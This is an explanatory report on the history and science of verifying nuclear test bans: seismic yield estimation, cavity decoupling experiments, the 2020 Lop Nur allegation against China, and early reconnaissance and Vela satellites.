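The American delegation at Technical Working Group 2 defended a different formula from the first one, which shows how unsettled the question was. When the Soviet Union accepted the 4.75 limit in March 1960, neither side knew that the limit would hold tests at the main Soviet site to about a quarter of the yield allowed in Nevada. The Kirgizia explosion earlier that month had hinted at this. American scientists got their first clear evidence from Gnome, a three-kiloton test that produced stronger signals than a five-kiloton test in Nevada.

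The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. Kazakhstan sits on old, cold rock that lets P waves through. Surface waves mostly avoid the hot zone, so seismologists could estimate the difference from outside the Soviet Union by plotting P-wave magnitudes against surface-wave magnitudes. Nevada's P-wave magnitudes were 0.3 to 0.4 units too low compared with Kazakhstan's.

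This difference caused the dispute over the TTBT's 150-kiloton cap. The National Academies' 1997 *Introduction* to monitoring research gives the average mb of a 150-kiloton explosion as 5.74 in Nevada and 6.12 at Semipalatinsk, the Soviet site that includes Balapan. An analyst who applied the Nevada scale to a 150-kiloton Soviet test would be off by 0.38 magnitude units. With B at 0.75, that error multiplies the estimated yield by 10^(0.38/0.75), or about 3.2, so the legal test would look like one of 480 kilotons.

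The US government subtracted a correction from Soviet magnitudes and raised it several times as evidence came in. Changing the correction by 0.1 changes the estimated yield by more than a third, so whether the Soviets appeared to be cheating depended on a value that was still under debate. In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty.

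The Office of Technology Assessment found the evidence for this weak. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit. Random error alone would produce this pattern, since a country that tests at the limit should have about half of those tests measured slightly above it. The State Department described its estimates as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95 times out of 100 the true yield lies between half and double the estimate. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues estimated the yields of the six largest tests in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. Their estimates from P waves alone ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons. Adding surface waves, where available, brought the average to just under 150.

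Sykes sat on the study's advisory panel, so his figures were not entirely independent of the study. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designed American warheads and had no obvious reason to excuse Moscow, also studied the pattern of Soviet tests and judged it consistent with the limit.

Some critics pointed instead to the marked growth of the largest explosions at the Kazakh site about two years after the treaty was signed. They took this as a sign that Soviet weapon designers had first obeyed the limit and then ignored it. But a similar pattern had appeared there in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests from its Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya. In a joint experiment in 1988, each side measured explosions at the other's test site, and the results confirmed the seismologists' corrections. According to the National Academies, researchers had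 come to understand the regional differences at about the time officials were making charges based on older, flawed science, and in some cases earlier. The improvement in monitoring did not change the government's verdict for several years, and doubts about measuring Soviet yields were also one reason the United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990.

### Romney's estimate of 1959

An earlier misjudgment probably mattered more. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told a Senate subcommittee that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be impossible to tell from a five-kiloton explosion. The experts at Geneva had estimated 20 to 100. Romney based his figure on the Hardtack II records and placed 100 to 500 of the earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China, where each might call for an on-site inspection. By the early 1970s seismologists had found that the true number for those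 two countries was approximately zero.

Richards and Zavales trace the error to three inputs:

- Romney thought that about 20,000 earthquakes a year reached magnitude 4. The modern figure is about 7,500.
- He thought that a network as dense as the one planned at Geneva could reliably detect events only down to a magnitude between 4 and 4.5. Later experience put the limit at 3 to 3.5, even for a thinner network.
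- He apparently used the first formula in the table, which gives a five-kiloton explosion a magnitude of about 4.4. At Balapan it would be about 5.0.

Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. On that basis, Romney's figures imply about 8,600 earthquakes a year worldwide at least as strong as a five-kiloton test. Correcting the count of earthquakes reduces this to about 3,200, and using the Balapan formula then reduces it to about 800, roughly a tenth of the original figure. Analysts can deal with the rest because they can identify nearly every event of magnitude 5 by its depth, location or surface waves.

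All three inputs were wrong in the direction that made a ban look harder to verify. Romney may not have slanted them, since he had very little data. The old estimates of Soviet earthquakes, for example, were extrapolated from records made in 1932 and 1936. By mid-1962 newer data had cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4 from 600 a year to 170. American officials then expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union. They asked for fewer inspections, but still more than the Soviet Union would accept.

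This episode is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to advance a technology because it will make agreements possible. The government correctly expected research to improve seismic monitoring, but it was wrong about how good monitoring already was and how soon it would be good enough.

### How far the threshold fell

Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismic monitoring had reached the level the United States wanted in 1963. The data they cite support this more firmly for events above about magnitude 4.5 than for smaller ones. The new worldwide network of standardized stations made it routine to compare the magnitudes of body and surface waves for events down to about magnitude 4.5. Sykes and his colleagues showed that depth and location identified 90 percent of events at or above that level as earthquakes, and that comparing the two magnitudes was enough to classify the rest.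 With some extra stations around Eurasia, this would have been enough to monitor the magnitude 4.75 limit that the United States proposed in 1960. But the goal in 1963 was closer to magnitude 4. The best evidence for identification at that level came from Nevada in 1971 and was not published for several years.

Richards and Zavales also estimate that the Geneva network of 170 posts, which was never built, would have detected events down to magnitude 3, about ten times better than Washington said it needed. They add that the largest improvements came not during the negotiations but after 1963, from monitoring Soviet weapons tests that a comprehensive ban would have stopped. That weakens the precedent somewhat, because by then the government funding seismic monitoring had given up trying to get the agreement it was first meant to verify.

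By 1985 an array in Norway could record a quarter-kiloton Soviet explosion 3,800 kilometers away with a signal about 30 times stronger than the noise. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment cautiously estimated that a network with no stations inside the Soviet Union would detect 90 percent of Soviet events of magnitude 3.5 or more and identify 90 percent of those above magnitude 4. About 180 earthquakes a year on Soviet land reach magnitude 4, so some 18 would remain unexplained. A government planning a secret test of that size would face a nine-in-ten chance that analysts identified it, far above the one-in-five chance needed to deter cheating in the simplest version of the inspection game. But the other side would have to decide how to respond to about 18 suspicious earthquakes every year, and false accusations also do harm.

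The agency judged overall that stations outside the Soviet Union could monitor tests above 10 kilotons with high confidence. Most experts thought that a good network inside the country, along with strict treaty rules, could lower this threshold to about five kilotons. The limits were this high because a country might muffle a test by setting it off in a cavity. Without muffling, outside stations could identify explosions of about one kiloton.

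By the time of the National Research Council's 2012 review, the network was much better because the CTBTO had certified most IMS stations. The main seismic stations of the IMS had a 90 percent chance of detecting an event of magnitude 3.8 anywhere in the world, or 3.4 in Europe, Asia and North Africa. For explosions this small, the review set B at 1 to avoid underestimating the yield. Magnitude 3.8 then corresponds to 0.22 kilotons where rock carries seismic waves well and 0.56 kilotons where it doesn't, and magnitude 3.4 corresponds to 0.09 to 0.22 kilotons. In countries of particular concern, the United States could detect explosions of about 20 tons by adding closer stations.

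American national technical means outperform the IMS, but most of what they produce is secret, which limits how far the United States can use it to convince other countries. Every member state receives the IMS data, however, so countries that distrust each other can argue about the same evidence.

The CTBTO (2026) says the IMS can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent or more, roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The IMS has 307 of its 337 planned facilities certified, and it detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Under the treaty, the CTBTO gives member states data and lists of events, screening out those that look like earthquakes, but each government decides whether an event was a nuclear test.

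### Matching waveforms and lowering the threshold further

Current research tries to extract weaker signals from stations that already exist. The usual detector only notices that the ground is shaking more than before, and ignores the shape of the wave. In waveform cross-correlation, a computer takes the record of a past event, slides it along the new data and calculates at each point how closely the two match:

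C = Σxₜyₜ / √(Σxₜ² · Σyₜ²)

Here x is the old record and y is a stretch of new data of the same length. C is close to 1 when the two have the same shape and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Two events in nearly the same place send waves through the same rock and leave similar records, so the method can find a signal too weak for an analyst to see.

*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) puts the gain at about a factor of ten, citing work published between 2004 and 2025. In trials where analysts checked the computer's results, the method found 50 to 70 percent more events than the CTBTO's official bulletin listed, and the extra events met the organization's own criteria. For a region of western China and its surroundings, the bulletin has listed more than 5,000 events since 2003 but appears complete only down to about magnitude 4, noticeably worse than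 the 3.4 that the 2012 review gave for Asia. The first figure is based on events that reached the final list and the second on the estimated chance that enough stations record an event, so they measure different things. Even so, the difference suggests that some events the stations record never reach the governments that rely on the bulletin. Kitov also applied the method to three days of data from around China's Lop Nor test site, where an American official alleges a secret test in June 2020. It produced 30 candidate events, which analysts have not yet reviewed.

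The method needs a recorded past event close to the new one, within a few kilometers when the station is near and a few tens of kilometers when it is far away. It would have nothing to match with a test in a place with no recorded earthquakes or explosions. It also does poorly after a large earthquake, when the noise consists of aftershocks that resemble the signal. Kitov notes that the mathematics works best when the background is random, and *Seismic noise suppression* (2026) combines arrays and cross-correlation with ways of making the noise more random.

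Seismologists also train machine-learning programs on large collections of earthquake records to pick out faint P and S waves. Nuclear tests provide much less training data. Countries had carried out a little over 2,000 by 1997, many of them in the atmosphere, and most of the underground ones took place at a handful of sites. A program trained on explosions in Nevada could easily misjudge explosions in Kazakhstan, as American analysts did. More sensitive monitoring also detects more earthquakes. About 21 events a day worldwide exceed magnitude 4, and about 210 exceed magnitude 3.

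## Could a state hide a nuclear test in an underground cavity?

A state could probably hide a small nuclear test in an underground cavity, but hiding one of several kilotons would be much harder. An explosion in a large enough cavity sends out weaker seismic waves than the same explosion packed tightly in rock, an effect called cavity decoupling. The theory first became a problem in the test ban talks in early 1959, before anyone had measured the effect. Experiments between 1960 and 1976 confirmed the effect but found it weaker than predicted. In February 2026, the US government accused China of having concealed a test this way in June 2020.

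### How a cavity muffles an explosion

In an ordinary underground test, the bomb sits in close contact with the rock. Much of its energy melts and deforms the rock around it, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, most of the bomb's energy goes into raising the pressure of the gas inside. If that pressure stays low enough, the walls flex slightly and spring back, and only weak waves escape. Seismologists call such an explosion fully decoupled, although some signal always gets out. Enlarging the cavity beyond this point doesn't weaken the waves further. If the explosion is too powerful for its cavity, it deforms the rock permanently and the muffling falls off steeply.

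Albert Latter was a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the US Air Force. According to Richards and Zavales, he presented preliminary results early in 1959 and claimed that a cavity could reduce the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, which would make all but the very largest tests undetectable.

The effect on a monitoring station's reading is easy to calculate. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, on which one unit stands for a tenfold change in the size of the waves. If a cavity divides the waves by a decoupling factor D, it lowers the magnitude by log₁₀ D:

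m(in cavity) = m(packed in rock) − log₁₀ D

A decoupling factor of 10 lowers the seismic magnitude by one unit, a factor of 70 lowers it by about 1.85, and Latter's 300 would lower it by about 2.5. For small explosions, the size of the waves is roughly proportional to the yield, so the test's apparent yield would be roughly its true yield divided by the decoupling factor, D.

The Berkner Panel considered the theory in March 1959 and thought a cavity could probably reduce the apparent yield about tenfold, depending on the rock. The network planned at Geneva was meant to identify most events equivalent to five kilotons or more. If cavities reduced signals tenfold, a 50-kiloton test could fall below that level. At Latter's figure of 300-fold, a test of 1,500 kilotons, about a hundred times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, could too. In practice nobody could fully decouple an explosion anywhere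 near that large, but the panel had no measurements to help it choose between the two estimates.

### What the experiments measured

In March 1960 the United States fired a series of chemical explosions, called Project Cowboy, in salt cavities. Richards and Zavales report that the results generally supported the theory, though with a factor lower than 300. Soviet scientists also fired chemical explosions in cavities, in the limestone of Kirgizia. These were separate from the 660-ton explosion there in March 1960, which produced strong seismic waves. Kitov, citing a 1997 analysis by Murphy and colleagues, gives a factor of around 5 to 10 for tests of this kind.

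Chemical explosions are small, so the United States then used nuclear ones. In 1964 it fired Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton device packed tightly in salt, which left a cavity behind. Two years later it fired Sterling, with a yield of 0.38 kilotons, inside that cavity. Waves from both explosions reached distant stations through the same rock, so analysts could compare the signals after allowing for the difference in yield. The National Research Council's *Dealing with Evasive Underground Nuclear Testing* (2012) puts the decoupling factor at 72, plus or minus 8. Denny and Goodman, who re-examined the records in 1990, concluded that Sterling was nearly fully decoupled and that a larger cavity could not have raised the factor much above 70.

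The Soviet Union ran a larger experiment of the same design at Azgir, now in Kazakhstan. In 1971 it detonated a 64-kiloton device packed in salt, which registered magnitude 6.06. In 1976 it detonated a device of 8 to 10 kilotons in the cavity left by the first, which registered 4.06. The magnitudes differ by two units, so the waves from the later test were 100 times smaller. Its lower yield explains a factor of 6.4 to 8. The cavity explains the rest, a factor of roughly 12 to 16, which agrees well with the published range of 12 to 15. This cavity muffled the explosion much less than Sterling's did because the explosion was too powerful for it.

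| Estimate or experiment | Explosion | Decoupling factor | Units off the magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latter, 1959 | theory only | up to 300 | up to 2.5 |
| Berkner Panel, 1959 | theory only | about 10 | 1.0 |
| Cowboy, 1960 | chemical, in salt | below 300 | below 2.5 |
| Kirgizia | chemical, in limestone | about 5 to 10 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Sterling, 1966 | nuclear, 0.38 kt, in salt | 72 | 1.86 |
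| Azgir, 1976 | nuclear, 8 to 10 kt, in salt | 12 to 15 | 1.1 to 1.2 |

Latter's figure was about four times the best result from a nuclear test. The Berkner Panel's figure of ten was far too low for Sterling but close to the result from Azgir, the only test in the table with a yield of several kilotons.

The Azgir records also allow an estimate of the signal from a larger test muffled by Sterling's factor. On the same proportional scale, a one-kiloton explosion packed in the salt there would register about magnitude 4.25. Muffling would lower that by 1.85 to 2.4, and a muffled ten-kiloton test would register 3.4. The International Monitoring System can reliably detect events of about magnitude 3.4 in Europe, Asia and North Africa, so it would probably detect a ten-kiloton test even with the best muffling anyone has achieved. The muffled one-kiloton test would produce waves a tenth as large,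 and detecting it would depend on good stations nearby.

Specialists disagree about whether foreign stations detected the 1976 test. Kitov writes that the cavity hid it from seismic observation outside the Soviet Union. The National Research Council, relying on a 1996 study by Lynn Sykes, reports that many stations in Europe and Asia recorded it well, as did stations as far away as Canada, and that news reports at the time identified it as a decoupled test. The Council's account is more convincing because it includes a magnitude and an error estimate from distant stations, while Kitov mentions the test only in passing.

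### The theory in the Geneva talks

American opponents of a test ban worried about cheating before Latter described a physical way to do it. In the spring of 1958, a US government panel under Hans Bethe reported that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, together with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. Edward Teller, a physicist who promoted nuclear weapons development, objected that the panel ignored deliberate evasion. He was just as unhappy with the Conference of Experts that summer. He wrote that in the contest between the bootlegger and the police, "the bootlegger has a great advantage".

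Teller's comparison is partly right, because a cheater chooses the time, place and method, and the monitor has to be ready for all of them. But an American bootlegger in the 1920s could be arrested and go back to work. A government caught testing in secret might lose the whole treaty, so it would need to be much surer of avoiding detection.

Although Bethe wanted a test ban, he joined Latter in presenting the theory to Technical Working Group 2 in late 1959. He recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole", which implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. After several meetings, the Soviet scientists conceded that the theory was valid but argued that nobody had shown it would work in practice. The British delegation then described several small TNT explosions it had set off in cavities that summer, which seemed to support Latter.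 The group could not think of any way to defeat the method.

This episode can be read as honest testing of a proposed system. The 1958 experts had not asked how a clever cheat would beat their system, as anyone designing one should. Bethe's part in the presentation supports this reading, since he had good reason to want the theory to fail. The physics also held up, and Sterling showed that a cavity can muffle an explosion by a factor of 70.

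The other reading is that a state that wanted no treaty could always raise the standard for verification. In 1958 the scientists had asked whether a network could tell an ordinary underground explosion from an earthquake. A year later the network also had to detect an explosion in an enormous cavity that nobody had dug. A denser network could meet that demand only until someone proposed a larger cavity. The delegations argued mostly about the seismic signal, not about what such a project would cost or how else it might be discovered.

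By the Berkner Panel's estimate, a 200-kiloton test in a cavity might have fallen below the magnitude 4.75 limit that the United States proposed in February 1960. The Eisenhower administration knew this when it made the offer, so it did not treat decoupling as a bar to every treaty, even if Teller did.

The United States tested underground until 1992 but never found out how well decoupling works at several kilotons, though it had plenty of opportunity. The National Research Council finds the shortage of data surprising, because critics had cited decoupling for 50 years as one of the main obstacles to verifying a ban. Governments prioritized and funded such experiments only at very small yields. This neglect casts some doubt on whether a treaty really depended on the answer, although it may also show that the weapons laboratories, which did the testing, had little interest in removing the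 obstacle.

### Why hiding a test takes more than hiding its signal

Experts generally agree that decoupling is impractical above ten kilotons. By 2012 the National Research Council's seismology subcommittee had gone further. It judged that tests of 1 to 10 kilotons with decoupling factors of 50 to 100 were not credible for the countries that worried the United States, and that existing monitoring would probably detect them.

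Part of the argument is that a would-be cheat cannot trust the calculations. Just before Sterling, a computer model predicted that the cavity would weaken the seismic signal by a factor of about 125, but the measured factor was 72. Later modelers adjusted their programs to fit Sterling, then applied them to Azgir and got 50 to 65, when the measured factor was 12 to 15. Two of these modelers gave a 1993 paper the subtitle "Simulation is easy. Prediction is difficult!" A government that relied on such a model at Azgir would have expected a signal about four times smaller than the actual one. A government planning a secret test would have to leave a very wide margin or give up the idea.

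A cavity muffles slow vibrations better than fast ones. For a ten-kiloton explosion, the calculated reduction in the signal is a factor of about 70 at low frequencies but only about 15 at ten vibrations a second. For one kiloton, the factor falls to about 30 at 15 vibrations a second and to 10 at 25. In 1959 seismologists worked mainly with the slower waves that reach distant stations. Modern instruments closer to the source often record vibrations of up to 20 a second where the rock carries waves well, as in most of Russia, around the Chinese test site and throughout North Korea.

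In such places, stations can also pick up very small explosions. One kiloton muffled by a factor of 70 produces a seismic signal like that of an explosion of about 15 tons, and the international network can detect one that size at Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site. In northeast China, seismologists have recorded chemical explosions of one or two tons from about 300 kilometers away. But detecting such a small event is easier than proving what it was, and the council is mainly confident about detection.

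A secret tester would also have to hide more than the seismic signal. Satellites or spies may notice the people and equipment needed before, during and after a test, and radioactive gas may escape. When American engineers cleared the air from a tunnel after Mill Yard, a small 1985 test in a cavity in Nevada, they released 5.9 curies of radioactive material into the atmosphere. A state that reused a cavity left by an old nuclear explosion in salt would run a different risk. Seismologists know where all the sizable ones are, and these lie in areas with very few earthquakes, so even a weak event there would attract attention. Much of this argument comes from Sykes, a long-standing advocate of a test ban, who also worked out the factor for Azgir.

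Each of these chances of exposure adds to the probability p that a cheat gets caught, and deterrence depends on the total. In 1959, scientists could estimate only the seismic part of p.

That judgment, though, covers only tests of one kiloton or more. According to Liang's summary of the council's wider report in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026), tests below 100 tons could help a state check the safety of its weapons and develop simple low-yield ones, and tests between 100 tons and one kiloton could help it improve its designs. The tests that are easiest to hide can therefore still be useful, especially to a state with little test data. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, and China has officially carried out 45.

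### The signal of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had used decoupling to conceal its testing. Liang calls this the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations as a CTBT signatory. In 2019 the State Department had expressed only "concerns" about activity at Lop Nur, the Chinese test site.

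Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw gave the evidence on 17 February. A station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometers from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 Greenwich time. Yeaw said there was very little possibility that it was anything other than "a singular explosion", according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). He declined to say whether the United States had evidence beyond the seismic record.

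China called the accusation groundless and said that the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests, which President Trump had announced in October 2025. The Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026) published an interview in which Li Song, China's ambassador to the international organizations in Vienna, pointed out that the CTBTO had found no event on that day consistent with a nuclear test. This was accurate but did not clear China, since a test below about 500 tonnes could escape the CTBTO's network. A few days after the interview, CTBTO (2026) added that its stations had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and that nobody could confidently establish their cause from this data alone.

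NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, found the same signal. Its P waves were strong compared with its S waves, which fits an explosion. But a small earthquake can produce the same pattern, especially when only one station has a good record. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

It is unclear whether the events happened at the Lop Nur test site. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, notes that the positions published by the CTBTO are well over 100 kilometers from the site. They are also about 60 kilometers from each other. With so little data, both positions could easily be wrong by a large margin, so the events could still have happened there.

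SWP, a Berlin institute that advises the German government on security, takes the accusation more seriously. Its paper *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) suggests that the earlier signal came from an explosion and the later one from the cavity collapsing. That sequence does occur in underground tests. However, a cavity muffles an explosion well when its walls spring back, so a collapse 12 seconds later would suggest that the muffling was poor. A collapse would also be harder to reconcile with SWP's own statement that the station recorded two explosions, which neither the CTBTO nor NORSAR supports.

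How large could the explosion have been? The answer depends on two uncertain numbers multiplied together:

- If the explosion was packed in rock, NORSAR puts its yield at 3 to 15 tonnes. Ben Dando, who heads its seismology work, spoke to NPR of perhaps tens of tons, and SWP reports a State Department estimate of 10.
- If a cavity muffled it, the likely factor is 20 to 40. This is the National Research Council's range for hard rock, and it is lower than the 70 measured in salt.

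Multiplying ten tons by 20 to 40 gives the 200 to 400 tons that SWP considers likely, while NORSAR's range gives 60 to 600. SWP argues that the explosion was probably nuclear because hundreds of tons would be unusually large for the chemical experiments the treaty permits. But that figure already assumes that somebody hid the explosion in a cavity, and nobody would have much reason to hide a permitted experiment so carefully. Without that assumption, the signal could have come from a chemical explosion of a few tons, as the independent analyst Christopher Wright said in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026).

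Decoupling makes an accusation like this very hard to refute. Once officials assume that a cavity hid most of the signal, they would expect a sizable test to produce only a weak signal, and even no signal would be compatible with one. The same reasoning, which counted against the monitoring network in 1959, now counts against the accused country.

Other public evidence has not helped much. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Joseph Rodgers and Joseph Bermudez of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington compare satellite photographs of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020. They report no significant change but add that a test could have taken place elsewhere on the large site or left no visible trace. They also suggest that the site suits decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. But the National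 Research Council had found no salt deposits there thick enough for it, and Liang notes that China's earlier tests took place in granite and other rock.

A magnitude 4.1 earthquake struck about 200 kilometers from the site that evening, more than an hour after the disputed signal, but Rodgers and Bermudez judged it unrelated. Kitov's search found 30 weaker candidate events, two-thirds of them between 06:00 and 15:00 Greenwich time. Kitov, who did not yet know the time of the alleged test, took this as a sign that most came from mining and other industry. The disputed signal, at 09:18, falls within the same hours, which weakly suggests ordinary blasting, but a nuclear test team might well work those hours too.

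More recent photographs show new tunnels, drilling rigs and roads at Lop Nur. This construction suggests that China wants to be able to test, which makes the allegation more plausible, but it is weak evidence of a test on a particular afternoon in 2020. SWP also notes similar construction at the American and Russian sites.

### What could settle the dispute

The public evidence is consistent with a natural earthquake, a chemical explosion or a nuclear test. If the event was a nuclear test, its yield is uncertain, and so is whether it took place in a cavity. The United States may have unpublished evidence for its case, such as photographs of equipment, intercepted conversations or radioactive particles collected by aircraft, but it has not said whether it has any of these.

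China probably also holds useful data, since its earthquake administration runs a large network of seismometers that is mostly closed to foreigners. Paul Richards, the Columbia geophysicist, told Science that these records could settle the matter and that others should encourage China to point to them. Several stations close to the event could determine its location and depth, and a depth of about ten kilometers would be enough to clear China of testing.

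The United States has chosen to improve its own instruments. On 30 September 2026 its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada test site. According to NNSA (2026), the experiment was aimed particularly at detecting decoupled explosions, "the type of test" it said China had conducted. Scientists recorded ground motion, low-pitched sound and electromagnetic signals, and sampled the air for tracer gases released with the explosion. They will use the data to check their models and refine the software used to detect foreign tests.

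The experiment seems to belong to a series of seven that Los Alamos National Laboratory and its partners are running without nuclear material. They detonated 16.3 metric tons of explosives in one of the experiments in October 2023. The series includes explosions packed in rock, partly decoupled and fully decoupled, so scientists can compare signals from the same place, as earlier scientists did with Salmon and Sterling.

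This should fill a gap, because the best measurements of decoupling come from salt. But Nevada's volcanic rock differs from Lop Nur's granite, and analysts have made mistakes before by applying Nevada's numbers to Kazakhstan. The new data can make estimates such as "20 to 40" less uncertain, but they cannot show what happened in 2020.

The purpose has also changed since 1959. Eisenhower's officials presented Vela Uniform as preparation for a wider test ban. In 2026 Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, presented the Nevada experiment as a message that America "will never be outmatched", and his agency's announcement did not mention a treaty.

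The CTBT has procedures for disputes of this kind. Osugi writes that governments could ask each other for clarification, directly or through the CTBTO, and then request an on-site inspection. Inspectors could look for hidden voids by measuring small differences in gravity and electrical resistance at the surface, or by sending vibrations into the ground. Governments could also reduce suspicion by giving advance notice of chemical explosions above 300 tonnes.

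None of these procedures can be used until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. Eight of them have never ratified it (China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States), and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and one reason senators gave was that nobody could adequately verify a ban in China and Russia. Doubts about hidden tests have therefore helped block the inspections that could resolve them.

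Even if the remaining states ratified the treaty tomorrow, inspectors would have trouble determining whether a test took place in June 2020. The explosion, if there was one, would predate the ban, and the short-lived radioactive gases that reveal a recent test would have decayed years ago. The treaty also limits the area of an inspection to roughly a square with sides of 32 kilometers, so a single compact search area could not include both of the positions that the CTBTO published. Inspections would be more useful in future disputes, and the organization has kept preparing for them. It planned to try out its instruments in a simulated inspection in Namibia in 2026.

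## Were reconnaissance satellites developed to make arms agreements possible?

The United States built its photographic satellites to spy on the Soviet Union and only later used them to verify arms agreements. It built a smaller group, the Vela satellites, to support a test ban, but the ban entered into force before the first one was launched. The spy satellites did more for arms control, largely because the two superpowers agreed in 1972 not to interfere with each other's satellites.

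### Corona

In the 1950s American officials knew that the Soviet Union was developing bombers and intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), but not how many it had or where it kept them. Intelligence estimates were far too high, and officials feared that the United States was falling behind. Between 1956 and 1960 U-2 spy planes flew 24 missions over Soviet territory without finding any ICBM bases. Eisenhower ended the flights after Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960.

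By then the CIA and the Air Force were already working on a satellite, Corona, which they passed off as a scientific program called Discoverer. According to the CIA's *About CORONA*, the satellite photographed the ground on film and dropped the film in a capsule with a parachute, and an aircraft caught the capsule in midair over the Pacific. The first 13 missions brought back no usable pictures. The 14th, in August 1960, photographed more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined. Within months analysts could see that the Soviet Union was well behind the United States in developing ICBMs.

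Arms control played no visible part in the decision to build the Corona satellites. The CIA wanted answers to urgent questions about Soviet forces, and the Defense Department used the pictures to map closed territory. Photographs that let analysts count missile sites also help military planners target them.

The CIA credits Corona with allowing American negotiators to specify terms they could verify in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). When Vice President Al Gore announced the release of the photographs in 1995, he said, by the CIA's account, that satellite coverage "gave us the confidence to pursue arms control agreements". Both statements come from a government praising its own program, and they are good evidence that negotiators relied on the photographs but much weaker evidence that the photographs brought about the agreements. The last Corona satellite was launched on 25 May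 1972, the day before Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I, so later satellites verified compliance with it.

### The Vela satellites and the test ban

The Vela satellites had the same origin as Vela Uniform, the seismology program. In late 1958 the three nuclear powers stopped testing, each trusting the others to do the same, and some Americans feared that the Soviet Union would continue in secret, perhaps in space. The Panofsky Panel, a group of scientists, concluded that satellites could detect explosions there. According to a U.S. Space Force history, the program's main purpose was to monitor the treaty then being negotiated in Geneva. The Atomic Energy Commission first flew its detectors in 1961 and 1962 on Discoverer satellites, whose name was also the cover for the Corona reconnaissance program.

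Accounts differ on when the first pair of Vela satellites was launched. They went up on the evening of 16 October 1963, Florida time, but some records give the 17th because, as *Vela 1A* notes, the launch came at 02:24 Universal Time. The three powers had signed the LTBT ten weeks before, on 5 August, and it had entered into force six days before, on 10 October. DARPA's *Vela* puts the launch three days after the signing, which cannot be right. The mistake may have come from the three days between President Kennedy's ratification of the treaty and its entry into force.

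DARPA also says the first sensors monitored the atmosphere. Sandia, whose engineers built the satellites' logic system, gives a different account in the Sandia Lab News article *Happy 60th birthday to Vela, watchman for nuclear detonations* (2023). It says the first satellites were meant to show whether such a system could detect explosions in outer space, and that none looked down at the Earth until the fourth pair, in April 1967.

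Vela's purpose fits the precedent better than Corona's does, but Sandia's version makes the Vela satellites less important to the treaty. None had flown when the US Senate approved it in September 1963, and for the next three and a half years governments had to detect atmospheric tests by other means, such as sound waves and radioactive debris. The Vela program may have reassured some senators that someone would soon be monitoring space.

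The satellites worked well. The United States launched twelve, and the last operated until 1984. According to *VELA*, a history of the program, they recorded about 40 events and lasted many times longer than planned.

### How a spying tool became a verification tool

U-2 flights over the Soviet Union violated its airspace, and Soviet forces could shoot the planes down. Satellites were harder to object to, partly because the Soviet Union had flown Sputnik over dozens of countries in 1957 without asking their permission. In the early 1960s Soviet diplomats at the United Nations still argued that states should not spy from orbit. They dropped this objection in 1963, when the Soviet Union was flying photographic satellites of its own.

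SALT I turned this tolerance into a rule. In Article V of the Interim Agreement on offensive weapons, reproduced in NTI's *SALT I*, each side promised to use its own national technical means to check the other's compliance, in keeping with international law. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's technical means or use deliberate concealment that impeded verification. The ABM Treaty, signed the same day, has nearly identical wording. Neither agreement mentions satellites, but Krepon (2010), in *National Blindness & National Technical Means*, calls "national technical means" a polite way of saying spy satellites.

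The promise not to conceal things made a cheat more likely to get caught. Suppose a satellite has a 10 percent chance of revealing a forbidden silo under camouflage netting, but a 60 percent chance of revealing the netting. If concealment is legal, the cheat has a 10 percent chance of getting caught, below the 20 percent threshold in the simplest inspection example. If concealment is itself a violation, the chance rises to at least 60 percent. The gain is smaller in practice, because a government is likely to respond to netting with a complaint and to a proven extra silo with something stronger.

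The rule also had a loophole, because it did not require either side to change its existing construction practices. Six days before the signing, the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, stressed that his government cared particularly about how the rule applied to submarines in shipyards and at their berths, where a state could hide a good deal under a roof.

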